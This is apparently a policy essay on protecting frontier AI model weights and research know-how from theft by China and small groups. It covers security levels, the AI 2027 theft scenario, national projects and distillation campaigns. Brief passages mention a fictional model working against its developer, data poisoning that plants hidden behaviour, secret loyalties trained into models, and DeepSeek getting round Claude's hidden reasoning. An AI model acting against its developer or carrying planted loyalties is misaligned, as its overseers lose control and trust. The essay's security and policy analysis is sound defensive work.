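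The main weakness of Brundage's plan is its timing. He expects the measures companies can afford now will not stop capable states from stealing the extremely powerful systems that will soon exist. RAND estimated in 2024 that the technology for SL5 might take about five years, while Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If both are right, then for about two years models will be valuable enough to attract a superpower's best hackers, and nobody will be able to reliably keep them out. During that time, companies can reduce the danger by running such models in fewer places and giving fewer people access.

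## Proposals to keep the weights from China

Other writers agree that terrorists might misuse stolen weights, but they worry most that China could steal a model able to do AI research by itself. They want American companies and the American government to start building defences years before anyone trains such a model.

### "Lock Down the Labs"

In June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early and influential case for keeping model weights from China. He made it in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of Situational Awareness, his essay series about the coming decade of AI. He thought the weights of the time mattered little, because a stolen copy of GPT-4 would not have helped China much without the know-how behind it. But he expected weights to matter enormously once a model could replace AI researchers. Because secure data centres take years to build, he argued that companies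 had to start on them at once.

His requirements resemble those of a weapons programme. All data centres, including those that only ran finished models, would have no outside connection and would be as well guarded as a military base. Researchers would work under constant monitoring in rooms built for classified information. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, would regularly test the defences.

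Aschenbrenner does not think companies can protect the weights on their own, because only a government can vet employees intensively enough or threaten them with prison for leaking. An unnamed security expert he cites estimated that even if companies made an all-out effort, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority. The expert thought reducing the chance of theft below 10% would take something close to a government project.

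He also predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. Outsiders cannot check that prediction. He expected leading American companies to pull far ahead of open models unless their secrets leaked. This looks wrong so far, since open models trail by perhaps three to six months. Leaks could explain the short gap, but so could independent discovery and published research.

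Ladish (2024), a former member of Anthropic's security team, had reached a similar conclusion that February in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He guessed that most companies were between SL2 and SL3, and thought they needed SL5 because the most capable states would realistically make leading AI companies a priority. He cited the F-35 fighter as a warning. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the plane's intellectual property, and China stole many of the plans by breaking into less secure contractors and working its way to the others. AI companies also depend on many suppliers.

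### How a theft uses up a lead

The central argument for putting China first is about time, and it runs in five steps:

1. An American company trains a model that can do its researchers' work. It runs many copies, and its research speeds up.
2. China, which is a year behind, steals the weights. It skips the training run and the discoveries that led to it.
3. A Chinese company runs the model on its own chips and sets it to work on a successor.
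4. The American company's lead shrinks from a year to little more than the time the theft took, plus whatever its larger stock of chips gives it.
5. The company had hoped to spend part of that year making its next models safe. Now it has to hurry, or China will overtake it.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years leaves a reasonable margin for safety work, while one or two months leaves none. Anthropic believes the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they act against chip smuggling and distillation. A single theft of model weights at the wrong moment could erase most of that lead.

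How much of the lead a theft erases depends on how many chips the rival has. Suppose the model lets its developer do research five times as fast as before, while the rival still works at the old speed. The developer can devote 80% of its effort to safety and still advance as fast as the rival. If the rival steals the model but has fewer chips, and so reaches only three times the old speed, the developer can devote 40% to safety and still match the rival's speed. If the rival has just as many chips, any effort the developer devotes to safety makes it advance more slowly than the rival. These figures assume that safety work does not improve the model's abilities, which is too pessimistic, since a model that follows instructions reliably is also more useful.

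American companies own far more chips than Chinese companies do, so they would probably keep some of their lead if China stole their weights now. Aschenbrenner expects this advantage to shrink, because he thinks China could build power stations and data centres faster than the United States.

The argument hardly applies to small groups, because a group with 96 chips could misuse a stolen model but could not run a research programme that threatens anyone's lead.

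Ladish adds that a thief would probably be less careful than the developer. Many plans for handling a powerful but possibly untrustworthy model rely on precautions such as testing it slowly and restricting what it may do. A government that steals a model because it feels it is losing a race is unlikely to follow the developer's plan.

The threat also depends on China wanting the weights. Hanania notes in *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant* that Aschenbrenner assumes the Chinese state is competent enough to see what AI could do and to direct resources towards it. There is some recent evidence on both points. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI a very plain idea, so both companies would know how to use a stolen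 model that can do AI research.

In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The warning slightly weakens the assumption that China would race ahead without precautions. However, the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

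### The theft in *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the best-known version of this argument, a scenario called *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In the summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, they call it their best guess and say they drew on trends, war games and expert feedback. It illustrates how a theft might happen, but an imagined timeline is not evidence that one will.

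A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its models mainly to speed up its own research. Agent-1 makes the company's progress on algorithms 50% faster, and Agent-2 triples it. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, but Chinese spies have been inside the company for years. In February 2027, they use an insider's administrator login to copy the weights from about 25 servers at once, taking about 4% of a 2.5-terabyte file from each. The theft takes less than two hours, and a monitoring program detects the transfer too late.

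The weights go to DeepCent, China's leading AI company in the story. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage because China has moved many of its chips to an isolated, well-defended site. Months later, OpenBrain finds signs that a newer model is working against it. The main argument against slowing down is that DeepCent is close behind.

This outcome assumes that AI greatly speeds up research by early 2027, before anyone has finished building strong defences. It also assumes that China has gathered enough chips to use the model and that OpenBrain has left a fast route out of its network. The last condition is the easiest for a company to change. If OpenBrain had capped the combined flow from all its servers at 10 megabits per second, the same theft would have taken 23 days instead of two hours.

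If automated research arrives in early 2027, which Anthropic considers plausible, companies do not have time to prepare. A reader who expects it only in the 2030s can accept the rest of the story and still conclude that there is enough time.

### Whether to wait for security

One response is to hold back the models until the defences are ready. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, published in December, Harjas (2026) argues that it makes no sense for America to let its companies push the frontier until they are secure against attacks by states. If China can copy the models, developing them quickly gains America nothing and leaves less time for safety, though the companies often defend their pace as necessary to stay ahead of China. Harjas points to the Hacktron break-in as a sign of how easily a state could get in, though the researchers behind it did not reach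 any weights.

If SL5 is not ready before 2028 or 2029 and Chinese companies are only months behind, they could overtake American companies that wait for it, without stealing anything. Aschenbrenner foresaw that a company without security in place would either press on and hand its model to China or wait and risk losing its lead, which is why he argued for starting work on security early.

Harjas's proposal is stronger if Chinese progress depends heavily on following American models, because slowing American development would also slow China's. The proposal would also have fewer drawbacks if companies held back only models that can automate research and kept improving the others.

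Another proposal is to accept slower research in return for security. Aschenbrenner argues that the United States is better off doing research at 90% speed and keeping its advantage than going at full speed and losing the advantage to Chinese theft. Whether this is right depends on the size of the lead and how much security slows research. Suppose a company is 12 months ahead, a theft would wipe out the lead, and security slows research by 10%. Over two years, security sets the company back 2.4 months, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points. If the lead is only six months, the reduction has to exceed 40 points. If the lead is 12 months but security slows research by 30%, the reduction has to exceed 60 points.

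Many of the people who most urgently want SL5 put the chance of theft without it at close to 100%, so even the last condition might not trouble them. But the calculation also shows that the case for slow, strict security weakens as China catches up by other means.

### Nevo's national sprint

Companies are unlikely to pay for SL5 on their own. Ladish guessed, without much confidence, that it would take about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that spent that much on security while its competitors did not would soon fall behind them. Ladish thought commercial incentives might be enough for SL3 and perhaps, at some companies, for SL4.

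*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, gives another reason why the market will not provide this level of security. If a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime, so the developer has little reason to look for one. Nevo therefore proposes a two-to-three-year programme led by the White House, covering software, hardware, staff, buildings and shared services such as counterintelligence.

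The military research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure code automatically and to prove mathematically that programs lack certain flaws. The government would give industry some of its own anti-tampering technology, which it has so far withheld, and trace where AI chips and their parts come from. The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would test important AI systems every three months by attacking them with zero-days and physical break-ins that commercial testers cannot match.

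The most expensive item is a set of data centres that the government would own and run together with companies, much as it does its national laboratories. They would cost tens of billions of dollars to build. Nevo would start with small prototypes that run models but do not train them. These could house a model in an emergency, if its developer discovered only after training that it was too dangerous to leave in an ordinary data centre.

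To address worries about cost and speed, Nevo proposes building the tools without requiring anyone to use them yet. Companies could carry on as before, and the government could demand SL5 if a model made it necessary. This makes the proposal acceptable to people who disagree about how soon that will be. However, someone still has to pay for the buildings in advance, and someone has to recognise when to move a model into them, because moving it after a thief has copied it is too late.

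Much of the programme would also hinder terrorists and criminals, whom Nevo expects AI to make more dangerous. But a government worried only about such small groups could leave out the most expensive parts, such as the data centres.

### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a March draft from Lisa Thiergart's SL5 Task Force, sets out a design for the top security level. It covers only measures that take years to prepare. By March, about 100 people were working on the task force's technical side, including security engineers from frontier companies. The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

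Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a company close to fully automating AI research, which they expect to earn more from using its best model for research than from selling access to it. The isolated network would have no public users, so the question of how to serve customers at SL5 largely disappears. The company could still sell access to less sensitive models from ordinary data centres.

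The isolated network contains smaller, stricter areas called weight enclaves, the only places where the weights exist in usable form. The model runs inside an enclave, and researchers elsewhere on the network use its answers. The table compares the design's main parts. Its last column is a judgement of how much a company would need each part if it feared only small groups.

| Part | What the draft requires | Needed against small groups? |
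|---|---|---|
| Network | No connection to any outside network | Usually not, and it would rule out public use |
| Weight enclave | Only tested and signed code may run, and hardware caps outgoing data | Yes, since it also stops disloyal staff |
| Links between sites | Two encryption devices in a row, from different makers | One good device would probably do |
| Building | No wireless devices, and windows only where safety codes demand them | Only partly |
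| Server racks | Metal shielding that cuts stray signals to a ten-billionth of their power | No, few groups could read the signals |
| Staff | Two people with the highest clearance present at all times | Yes, against leaks by one person |

The cap on outgoing data is meant to work even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the attack. Thiergart and colleagues do not give a number for the cap, because it depends on the size of the model, but they suggest ways to operate under a low one. For example, many models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning makes up 90% of the text, the company can delete it inside the enclave and set the cap ten times lower.

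Researchers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave, as most now do when they study a model. Code written by the AI would run in confined areas outside the enclave. Each enclave would also have to fit in one building, and the company could not connect two of them by network. To move more data than the cap allows, staff would have to carry encrypted drives between sites. These limits could make it impossible to train one model across several data centres, unless engineers find a method that needs to exchange data only about once a day.

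Thiergart and colleagues say they do not know whether any long-distance link can withstand attack by a leading state. They also acknowledge that no one can reliably detect poisoned training data, which an attacker could use to plant hidden behaviour in a model. The draft requires companies to hold incoming data in a separate area and screen it, but they concede that the best current screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

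The six-month preparation time may also be too long. If a model begins to speed up research soon after training, a rival has half a year to steal it while the company moves behind its new defences. The company could avoid this by moving before it trains the model, but then it has to accept the restrictions without knowing what the model will be able to do.

### Sealing the weights inside hardware

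In 2024, RAND proposed a tamper-resistant box for weights. The main obstacle is the size of the models. A large model needs at least eight of the newest chips, and often many more, so it cannot fit in a single small device, and the chips have to form the box together.

In the design Thiergart and colleagues describe, each chip would store its own secret key, decrypt the weights only inside itself, and block its host computer from reading its memory. It would encrypt everything it sends to neighbouring chips, and could erase its contents if someone tried to open it. A technician who controlled the whole server would then see only encrypted data.

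Chips now on sale cannot yet do this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on a secure area in the server's main processor for protection, and manufacturers do not promise that this area will withstand physical attacks. An insider with administrator rights, like the one in *AI 2027*, could therefore attack the processor instead of the AI chip. Chip designers must add the missing features before production starts, so the task force wants companies to approach manufacturers years ahead.

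Even a well-sealed chip could leak weights through a combination of approved programs that are each harmless alone. One program might copy some weights into a working area, and another might send out whatever that area contains. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, addresses this by having the chip check the order of its tasks. Another option is to allow only a few large programs that engineers have checked both individually and together, though these would be harder to write.

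Specialists rate the idea as important but not as one of the most cost-effective. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere to rank possible projects. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first in importance, confidential computing fourth, and a secure module for weights eighth. None of the six projects rated most cost-effective involved hardware, and the top one was an online collection of security tools and guidance. Three of the authors work for a company that sells security testing and audits, so the company has an interest in some of the other recommendations.

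Secure hardware would serve both aims better than an isolated network does. With it, a company could run its model in many buildings and for millions of customers without trusting everyone with physical access to the machines.

### Vetting without government powers

A company that wants to keep its weights from China also has to consider whom China could recruit. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) shares Hendrycks's concern about Chinese nationals at American companies, but adds that China recruits American citizens who have family or financial ties there. A ban on Chinese nationals would exclude many loyal researchers and still miss some of the people China can pressure.

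Thiergart and colleagues propose sorting jobs into five levels according to the access each job gives. Staff at the third level would have to report foreign contacts, those at the fourth would have to announce their travel, and those at the fifth would have to accept limits on later employment. Only people at the fifth level could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and the company would check them again every 13 months.

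Employees at every level would fill in a long form modelled on the SF-86, which the American government uses for security clearances. Brundage mentions that Chinese hackers stole millions of completed forms from the government, and Ladish points out that the answers, about debts, relationships and foreign contacts, are what a blackmailer wants to know. A company that collects the same information about its researchers creates another target for hackers, and has to guard it almost as carefully as the weights.

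Private vetting may not be good enough, because a company can use only lawfully available sources. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a company can reach SL5 without the government's help. Nevo suggests changing employment law so that AI companies can screen staff more thoroughly, as operators of nuclear plants already do.

Weight enclaves make the problem smaller, as Brundage's restricted interfaces would, but they do not help with what researchers carry in their heads.

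### Why the know-how needs guarding too

Algorithmic insights are the methods behind the models, such as designs, training recipes, and ways to make a finished model cheaper or more capable. China could use them to catch up without obtaining any weights. RAND illustrates the difference with training a model on people's ratings of its answers, a technique that made chatbots far more useful. A rival that stole this method before its publication would not have gained a model to run, but could have improved every model it trained afterwards.

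Like the designs that Ding took from Google, a stolen training method is directly useful only to a thief with chips, data and skilled engineers, which China has and most small groups lack. The two aims therefore differ most clearly in what a company has to protect. A company that fears only terrorists can spend most of its effort on weights, but if it fears China it has to protect its training methods too.

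Small groups could still benefit in some cases. They could sell an insight to a state, and RAND notes that some methods for improving a finished model are cheap enough for a few people to use on a model they have downloaded.

Aschenbrenner thought stolen insights could be worth as much to China as 10 to 100 times more computing power. The estimate mentioned earlier is that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, a tenfold reduction takes about 27 months and a hundredfold reduction more than four years. If Chinese companies are only six months behind in their methods, the theft would reduce the computing power they need by a factor of about 1.7. His figures are plausible only for a breakthrough that the rest of the world would take years to find.

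RAND's report of July 2026 applies its approach to weights to this know-how. The project consulted 20 experts, half of them at a workshop in San Francisco, and listed 44 ways to obtain insights. Most also work against weights. Six are new:

- planting training data that makes a model give away secrets;
- learning from former employees;
- drawing people out in conversation;
- watching or listening from outside the building;
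- doing the same from inside it;
- looking over someone's shoulder.

The new methods work because a valuable idea can be short enough to pass on in conversation. RAND found no strong link between an insight's value and how hard it is to steal. The experts worried most about human sources, including staff who reveal secrets accidentally.

RAND mainly proposes dividing the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. Its five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to the same five classes of attack as the levels for weights, and a company applies them in addition to its protection for weights.

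| Level | Main additions |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private test versions of models, monitoring of important computers |
| ISL2 | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it, procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with code names, no personal devices, software that flags unusual behaviour |
| ISL4 | Shielded and soundproof rooms, strict travel rules, false information planted to trace leaks |
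| ISL5 | Government-style clearances, no remote work, living quarters on site |

A company can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. RAND gives the example of the fourth level for weights and the second for insights. This suits a company that worries about a rival stealing a finished model but expects its methods to become known soon anyway.

At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most secret compartments. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, so this rule could slow them more than any restriction on weights. RAND's experts mostly agreed that the higher levels would work better and cost a great deal, but disagreed about whether protecting the insights was worth the cost.

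Brundage thinks companies cannot keep most of their ideas secret, but Aschenbrenner is more hopeful. He estimates that only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough, and points to trading firms, which keep their methods secret even though an employee could explain them in an hour. The comparison supports the idea that companies can guard a few major breakthroughs for a year or two, but it is weaker evidence that they can guard the hundreds of small improvements that also go into a model.

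### How long a defence has to hold

Some specialists think no system can keep out a determined superpower. Ladish partly agrees, since he believes leading states can break into almost any target. But each attack is expensive. A state that uses a zero-day risks revealing it and may have to spend millions of dollars on a replacement. Better security forces a state to choose fewer targets and spend more time on each.

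Aschenbrenner also argues that American companies can have imperfect defences as long as they improve faster than China's efforts to defeat them. In 2024, he thought China had not yet grasped how important AI would become. The plans that jacquesthibs reports suggest that Chinese companies, at least, are starting to grasp this.

Slowing a theft is useful because weights lose value over time. If a company replaces its best model every six months and a thief needs a year to copy one, the thief always gets a model two generations old, which would protect most of the company's lead over China.

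But old weights are still valuable to a rival that has nothing as good. If China had no automated researcher of its own, a year-old copy of an American one would let it start automating research. A company that has trained such a model therefore has to keep guarding it after moving on to a better one, or delete every copy.

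## One national project or several companies

Guarding every copy of a model is easier when few organisations have one. The US government could help merge the country's leading AI companies' work into one national project, or help shut down every project except the leading one.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), an essay from the research institute Forethought, considers whether it would be wise to centralise Western development of AGI (artificial general intelligence) in a single project. AGI means AI that can match people at almost all intellectual work. "Western" in practice means American, because the authors assume that no other Western country will build AGI soon. In the replies to the forum version, one author explains that development counts as centralised only if a single project does all the pre-training, the long first stage that gives a model its general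 abilities. Several companies under strict common rules would still count as several projects.

### Fewer systems to defend

Every company that trains frontier models has its own login systems, software and security staff, and a thief has to get past only one company's defences. A merged project would have fewer systems to protect. One commenter notes that its engineers would have to check one set of software libraries instead of three slightly different ones. The project could also spend more on security than any single company, and its government ties would give it access to the protection the government uses for its own secrets.

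Another commenter argues that several companies are only as safe as the least careful of them, and illustrates this with invented figures. A hacker has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. With three companies, the hacker has to divide the effort and has only a 33% chance at each, but the chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. To be as safe as the single project, each of the three would have to limit the hacker's chance to about 21%.

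Forethought's authors reply that several projects need only be safe enough, not as safe as one would be. One of them expects the American government could bring two to five projects up to SL4 and perhaps SL5, though they admit they are not security experts. Five projects could share designs for secure chips and buildings, so that part of the work would cost little more for five than for one. Guards, vetted staff and the government's best testers are harder to share.

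### A larger and richer target

Some of the attack surface grows with the number of people and buildings, regardless of how many organisations they belong to. In an example from the replies to *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, three companies with 100 employees each become a national project with 1,000, because a government that wants to beat China spends heavily on staff. If everyone has access to the weights and the project is 99.9% confident in each person, the chance that at least one would steal them is 26% among 300 people and 63% among 1,000. Restricted interfaces would avoid much of this increase.

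Know-how is harder to restrict. One commenter thinks more projects mean more people who could talk or spy. But a merger would bring every company's methods together, so a single well-placed agent might learn all of them.

A merger might also persuade China to attack harder and sooner, before the project had finished its defences. One commenter objects that the authors should compare models of equal ability, because a thief gains as much from a given model whether a company or the government trained it, and the government would probably guard it better. An author answers that if the American government pooled all its resources to build AGI, China's leaders would conclude from the merger itself that AGI matters more than anything else and that the United States wants to dominate.

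The commenter found this plausible but pointed out that a merger might send a different message if its purpose was safety. The answer also depends on China not yet trying as hard as it can to steal the weights. If Chinese spies already treat American weights as a top priority, a merger would provoke little extra effort.

Another commenter notes that an early theft does less harm if the models are still weak. The risk is greatest if pooling the companies' chips produces a dangerous model before the defences are ready. Several commenters instead expect government bureaucracy to slow the research. That would leave more time to build defences, but it would also let China catch up without stealing anything.

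### More help against small groups than against China

Forethought concludes that a merger is more likely to prevent proliferation than to stop China from stealing the weights. Better security stops weaker thieves first, and China is among the most capable attackers and has the strongest reasons to persist.

Suppose 20 criminal groups each have a 1% chance per year of stealing a model from one of several companies, and China makes one attempt a year with a 40% chance of success. Suppose also that merging the companies into one national project reduces each group's chance to 0.2% and China's chance per attempt to 25%, but China responds by making three attempts a year. The yearly chance that at least one criminal group succeeds would fall from 18% to 4%, while China's chance of at least one success would rise from 40% to 58%.

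These figures are invented, and the result for China depends entirely on the extra attempts. If China still tried only once a year, the merger would help against China too. One commenter objects that a harder theft takes China more effort and should therefore discourage it. An author replies that a given increase in difficulty discourages China less than other thieves, and that fear of losing the race could outweigh the extra effort.

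### Where a model's copies are

Merging several companies into one national project reduces the number of developers, but the number of copies of the weights depends on how the project serves its users. Anthropic, for example, is one company, but customers can use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Anthropic's own service.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Anthropic's Claude through a cloud service called Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* explains that Amazon keeps a separate account for each model developer in every region where Bedrock operates. Amazon's staff run these accounts and copy in the developer's software for running and training its models. The developer has no access to the accounts. This keeps customers' questions private from Anthropic, but it also prevents Anthropic from searching the logs for signs of theft, so Anthropic has to rely on Amazon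 to notice a theft.

In May 2026, AWS (2026) announced another service, Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic runs this service itself, and it processes customers' data outside AWS's security boundary. Amazon customers can therefore reach Claude through two operators with separate defences. Anthropic also runs the model on Microsoft's cloud, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*.

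The copies are in several countries. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists the United States, Canada, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region as places where customers can keep their processing. The weights have to be on the chips that do the processing, so there must be copies in at least North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Google Cloud can also redirect requests from a crowded American region to one in Europe, which requires a working copy in both.

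Outsiders cannot easily count the sites that hold a model's weights. AWS's *Regional availability* lists 32 regions, including Cape Town and Bahrain, where customers could send requests to Claude Opus 4.6. But AWS did not promise to process those requests in the region where they started, so many of the 32 may hold no weights.

Customers push companies to run models in more places, often because of rules about where they may process data. InfoQ (2026) quotes Thomas Walawgo, an IT architect in cancer care, whose organisation uses OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud because it needs a guarantee that its data will be processed in the EU. Microsoft could not yet offer that guarantee for Claude. A national project that served the public would face the same demands, while one that worked only for the government could keep its weights in a few American buildings.

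RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems even at SL2, because many other controls depend on it. At SL3, a company that uses a cloud provider needs a network reserved for sensitive data and machines it shares with no other organisation. A company with several cloud providers has to put these protections in place at each one.

Forgotten copies of the weights are another danger, because a company cannot guard a copy it doesn't know about. A researcher may make a temporary copy and never delete it, or a training run may leave old versions behind. RAND describes how attackers found Uber's user data in backups that the company protected less well than the originals. In 2017, a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB drive in the street with the airport's security plans on it, including those for protecting the Queen. A full set of weights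 needs a much larger drive.

### How much risk each extra site adds

Suppose each site has a 2% chance per year of losing a copy of the weights, and a loss at one site does not affect the chance at another. The chance that all *n* sites keep their copies safe is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The last column of the table assumes that better security reduces the risk at each site to 0.5%.

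| Sites | Chance of at least one loss at 2% per site | Chance at 0.5% per site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 6% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 30 | 45% | 14% |

Thirty well-guarded sites are slightly safer than ten ordinary ones. A developer that wants to serve many countries can therefore make up for the extra copies of its weights with better security, but it has to pay for that security at every site.

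This calculation works fairly well for proliferation, because the likely thieves are unconnected criminals and employees who take whatever opportunity they find, and each new building gives a few more of them a chance to steal the weights.

The calculation fails against a state, which can study all the sites and attack the weakest. Suppose a state's operation has a 10% chance of success at each of nine sites and a 60% chance at a carelessly run tenth. A state that chose a site at random would have a 15% chance, but one that studied the sites first would choose the tenth and have a 60% chance. Making the nine strong sites perfectly secure would not reduce that. Bringing the tenth up to their standard, or removing the weights from it, would reduce the chance to 10%.

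One weakness can also expose many sites. Data centres that run the same software share its flaws, and one administrator's login may work in all of them. A state with a zero-day for that software could enter any of the thirty, so closing most of them would hardly reduce the risk of theft.

When a developer closes all but one of its sites, the risk at the remaining site may also rise, because attackers who used to spread their efforts over ten sites would concentrate on one. If the risk of theft was 2% at each site, closing nine of the ten still reduces the overall chance of a theft unless the risk at the last site rises above 18%. But if several companies moved their models into one building, a single break-in could expose all their models, so a smaller rise in risk might cancel the benefit.

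### When the home government is the threat

A government can send police to any data centre in its country. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect from an intelligence service using state power in its own country. The same reasoning applies to a copy that an American company keeps abroad, since the host government can seize the building or pressure local staff. Each new country where weights are kept therefore adds a possible state attacker, apart from any legal limits on hosting them there.

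A developer's own government has the most power over it. The government can pass laws, issue secret orders or threaten employees with prison, and in a national project it already controls the weights. Limits on outgoing data do not stop someone who is entitled to run the model where it is. A rule that two people must approve each access gives little protection if both take orders from the same official.

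A government that helps companies with security also learns about their defences. RAND expects that companies will probably need help from national security agencies to reach SL5, but its list of attacks includes some by those agencies. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a maker of encryption devices, and weakened its products. The American government has a formal process for deciding whether to report zero-days or keep them for its own use. An agency that tests a developer's defences could likewise keep the flaws it finds for its own use.

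Forethought thinks the main reason to oppose a merger is that it would probably concentrate power. A single project would have no Western competitor with similar models and no commercial pressure to sell its best ones, so a small group could keep them for itself. The group might use them to seize control of the country. It might also train the models to have secret loyalties, meaning hidden tendencies to serve the group's interests, and fewer outside experts would be able to expose them.

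Keeping the companies separate does not remove this danger. One commenter expects the American government to take control of AGI development without merging the companies, by placing officials inside them or using emergency powers. Companies can also hold too much power. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that restricting access for safety's sake is leading towards a world in which a handful of companies decide who can work at the frontier.

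The case against a merger is strong because a merger would almost certainly concentrate power by removing competitors, while it could either increase or reduce Chinese theft. But if stolen weights could help terrorists kill billions of people, even a small reduction in that risk might justify a great deal of concentrated power. Forethought names this as one way it could be wrong, and says it would also reconsider if only a single project could be secure enough.

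### Partial mergers

In the replies to *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, one of its authors proposes a compromise. A single "Pre-Training Project" would train the base models and test them for catastrophic risks, and more than five companies would adapt them and sell access. The project could not sell anything itself or lobby politicians. This would preserve competition, but if each company received the weights, thieves would have at least six organisations to target. The project could instead keep the weights and let the companies train them further through a restricted interface, but the companies would then depend on it completely.

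Forethought also suggests requiring the leading developer to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. This would limit the leader's power but create more copies to guard. Someone worried about China could accept this if Chinese companies already had models as good, but someone worried about terrorists would first want to know whether the models could help make a pathogen.

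Under Nevo's proposal, separate companies would continue to develop models but store the weights in government-owned data centres. This would provide much of the security of a merger, including strong protection against foreign states, without ending competition. But the companies' most dangerous models would be in buildings that the government partly controls. Requiring separate keys from the company and the government to unlock the weights would make it harder for either to misuse them alone, though a government could still force a company to hand over its key.

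If a full merger happened anyway, it would need internal checks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends specialised auditors, a risk team separate from the people who manage the risks, and response plans for both theft of the weights and internal power grabs. Forethought doubts these checks would be enough, because a project with vast power could ignore them.

If there are several projects, their number also matters. In a later reply, an author who had become more worried about racing still thought two projects were probably better than one, but probably also better than six. Two projects could expose each other's abuses, and the government would have far fewer sites to secure than with six.

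Some proposals would include other countries. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is a set of papers on building AGI through a collaboration between governments. One commenter on the earlier essay thinks such a project would have fewer security problems, because most of the states able to steal the weights would be members. Another expects the members' spies to take what they learn home to secret national projects. A joint project might therefore remove a rival state's reason to steal the finished model while making the know-how much easier to take. It would do little to keep terrorists from getting the weights, and every member that insisted on its own copy would add another place to steal the weights from.

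## Distillation campaigns and restricted release

Reducing the number of copies of the weights does nothing to prevent distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. It needs only accounts to query that model, and the weights stay on the developer's servers.

### What distillation transfers

In the original method of distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to every possible next word. Customers of closed models can't see those probabilities, so outsiders use a looser method, described in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026). They send the teacher large numbers of requests and train the student on the answers. They can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts at a task and train the student on the grades.

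Answers that show step-by-step reasoning are the most valuable, because they teach a method as well as a result. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026) found that a distilled model reasoned more flexibly, tried more approaches to a problem and kept better track of its own thinking than the model it started from. Developers usually hide most of their models' reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out.

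The distiller gets no weights or code, so it needs a capable model of its own to start from, as well as chips and engineers. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that answers from some teacher models unexpectedly make a student model worse. The best models also need extensive training on their own output, which no teacher can supply. Small groups can still afford distillation if they start from an open model. A Stanford group trained a LLaMA model on answers from an OpenAI model for less than $600.

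Anthropic expects distilled models to lack the safeguards of the original. However, the original model's refusals limit what a distilled model can learn. If Claude won't explain how to make a pathogen, a model trained on its answers can learn little from them about making one. Distillation therefore transfers reasoning and programming skills more easily than the knowledge a bioterrorist would want. Hacking skills fall in between, since they build on ordinary programming.

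### The accusation against six companies

In a joint cybersecurity advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies allege that the companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and they call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

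| Company and its models | American models it allegedly distilled | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (R1, V3) | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi K2, K3) | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | 3.4 million |
| MiniMax (M2) | Claude, Gemini | 13 million |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Claude, GPT | No figure |
| StepFun (Step 4) | Claude, GPT | No figure |
| Z.AI (GLM) | Claude, GPT | No figure |

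Anthropic published its counts in February 2026 and said the three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It traced the accounts through network addresses, shared payment methods and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

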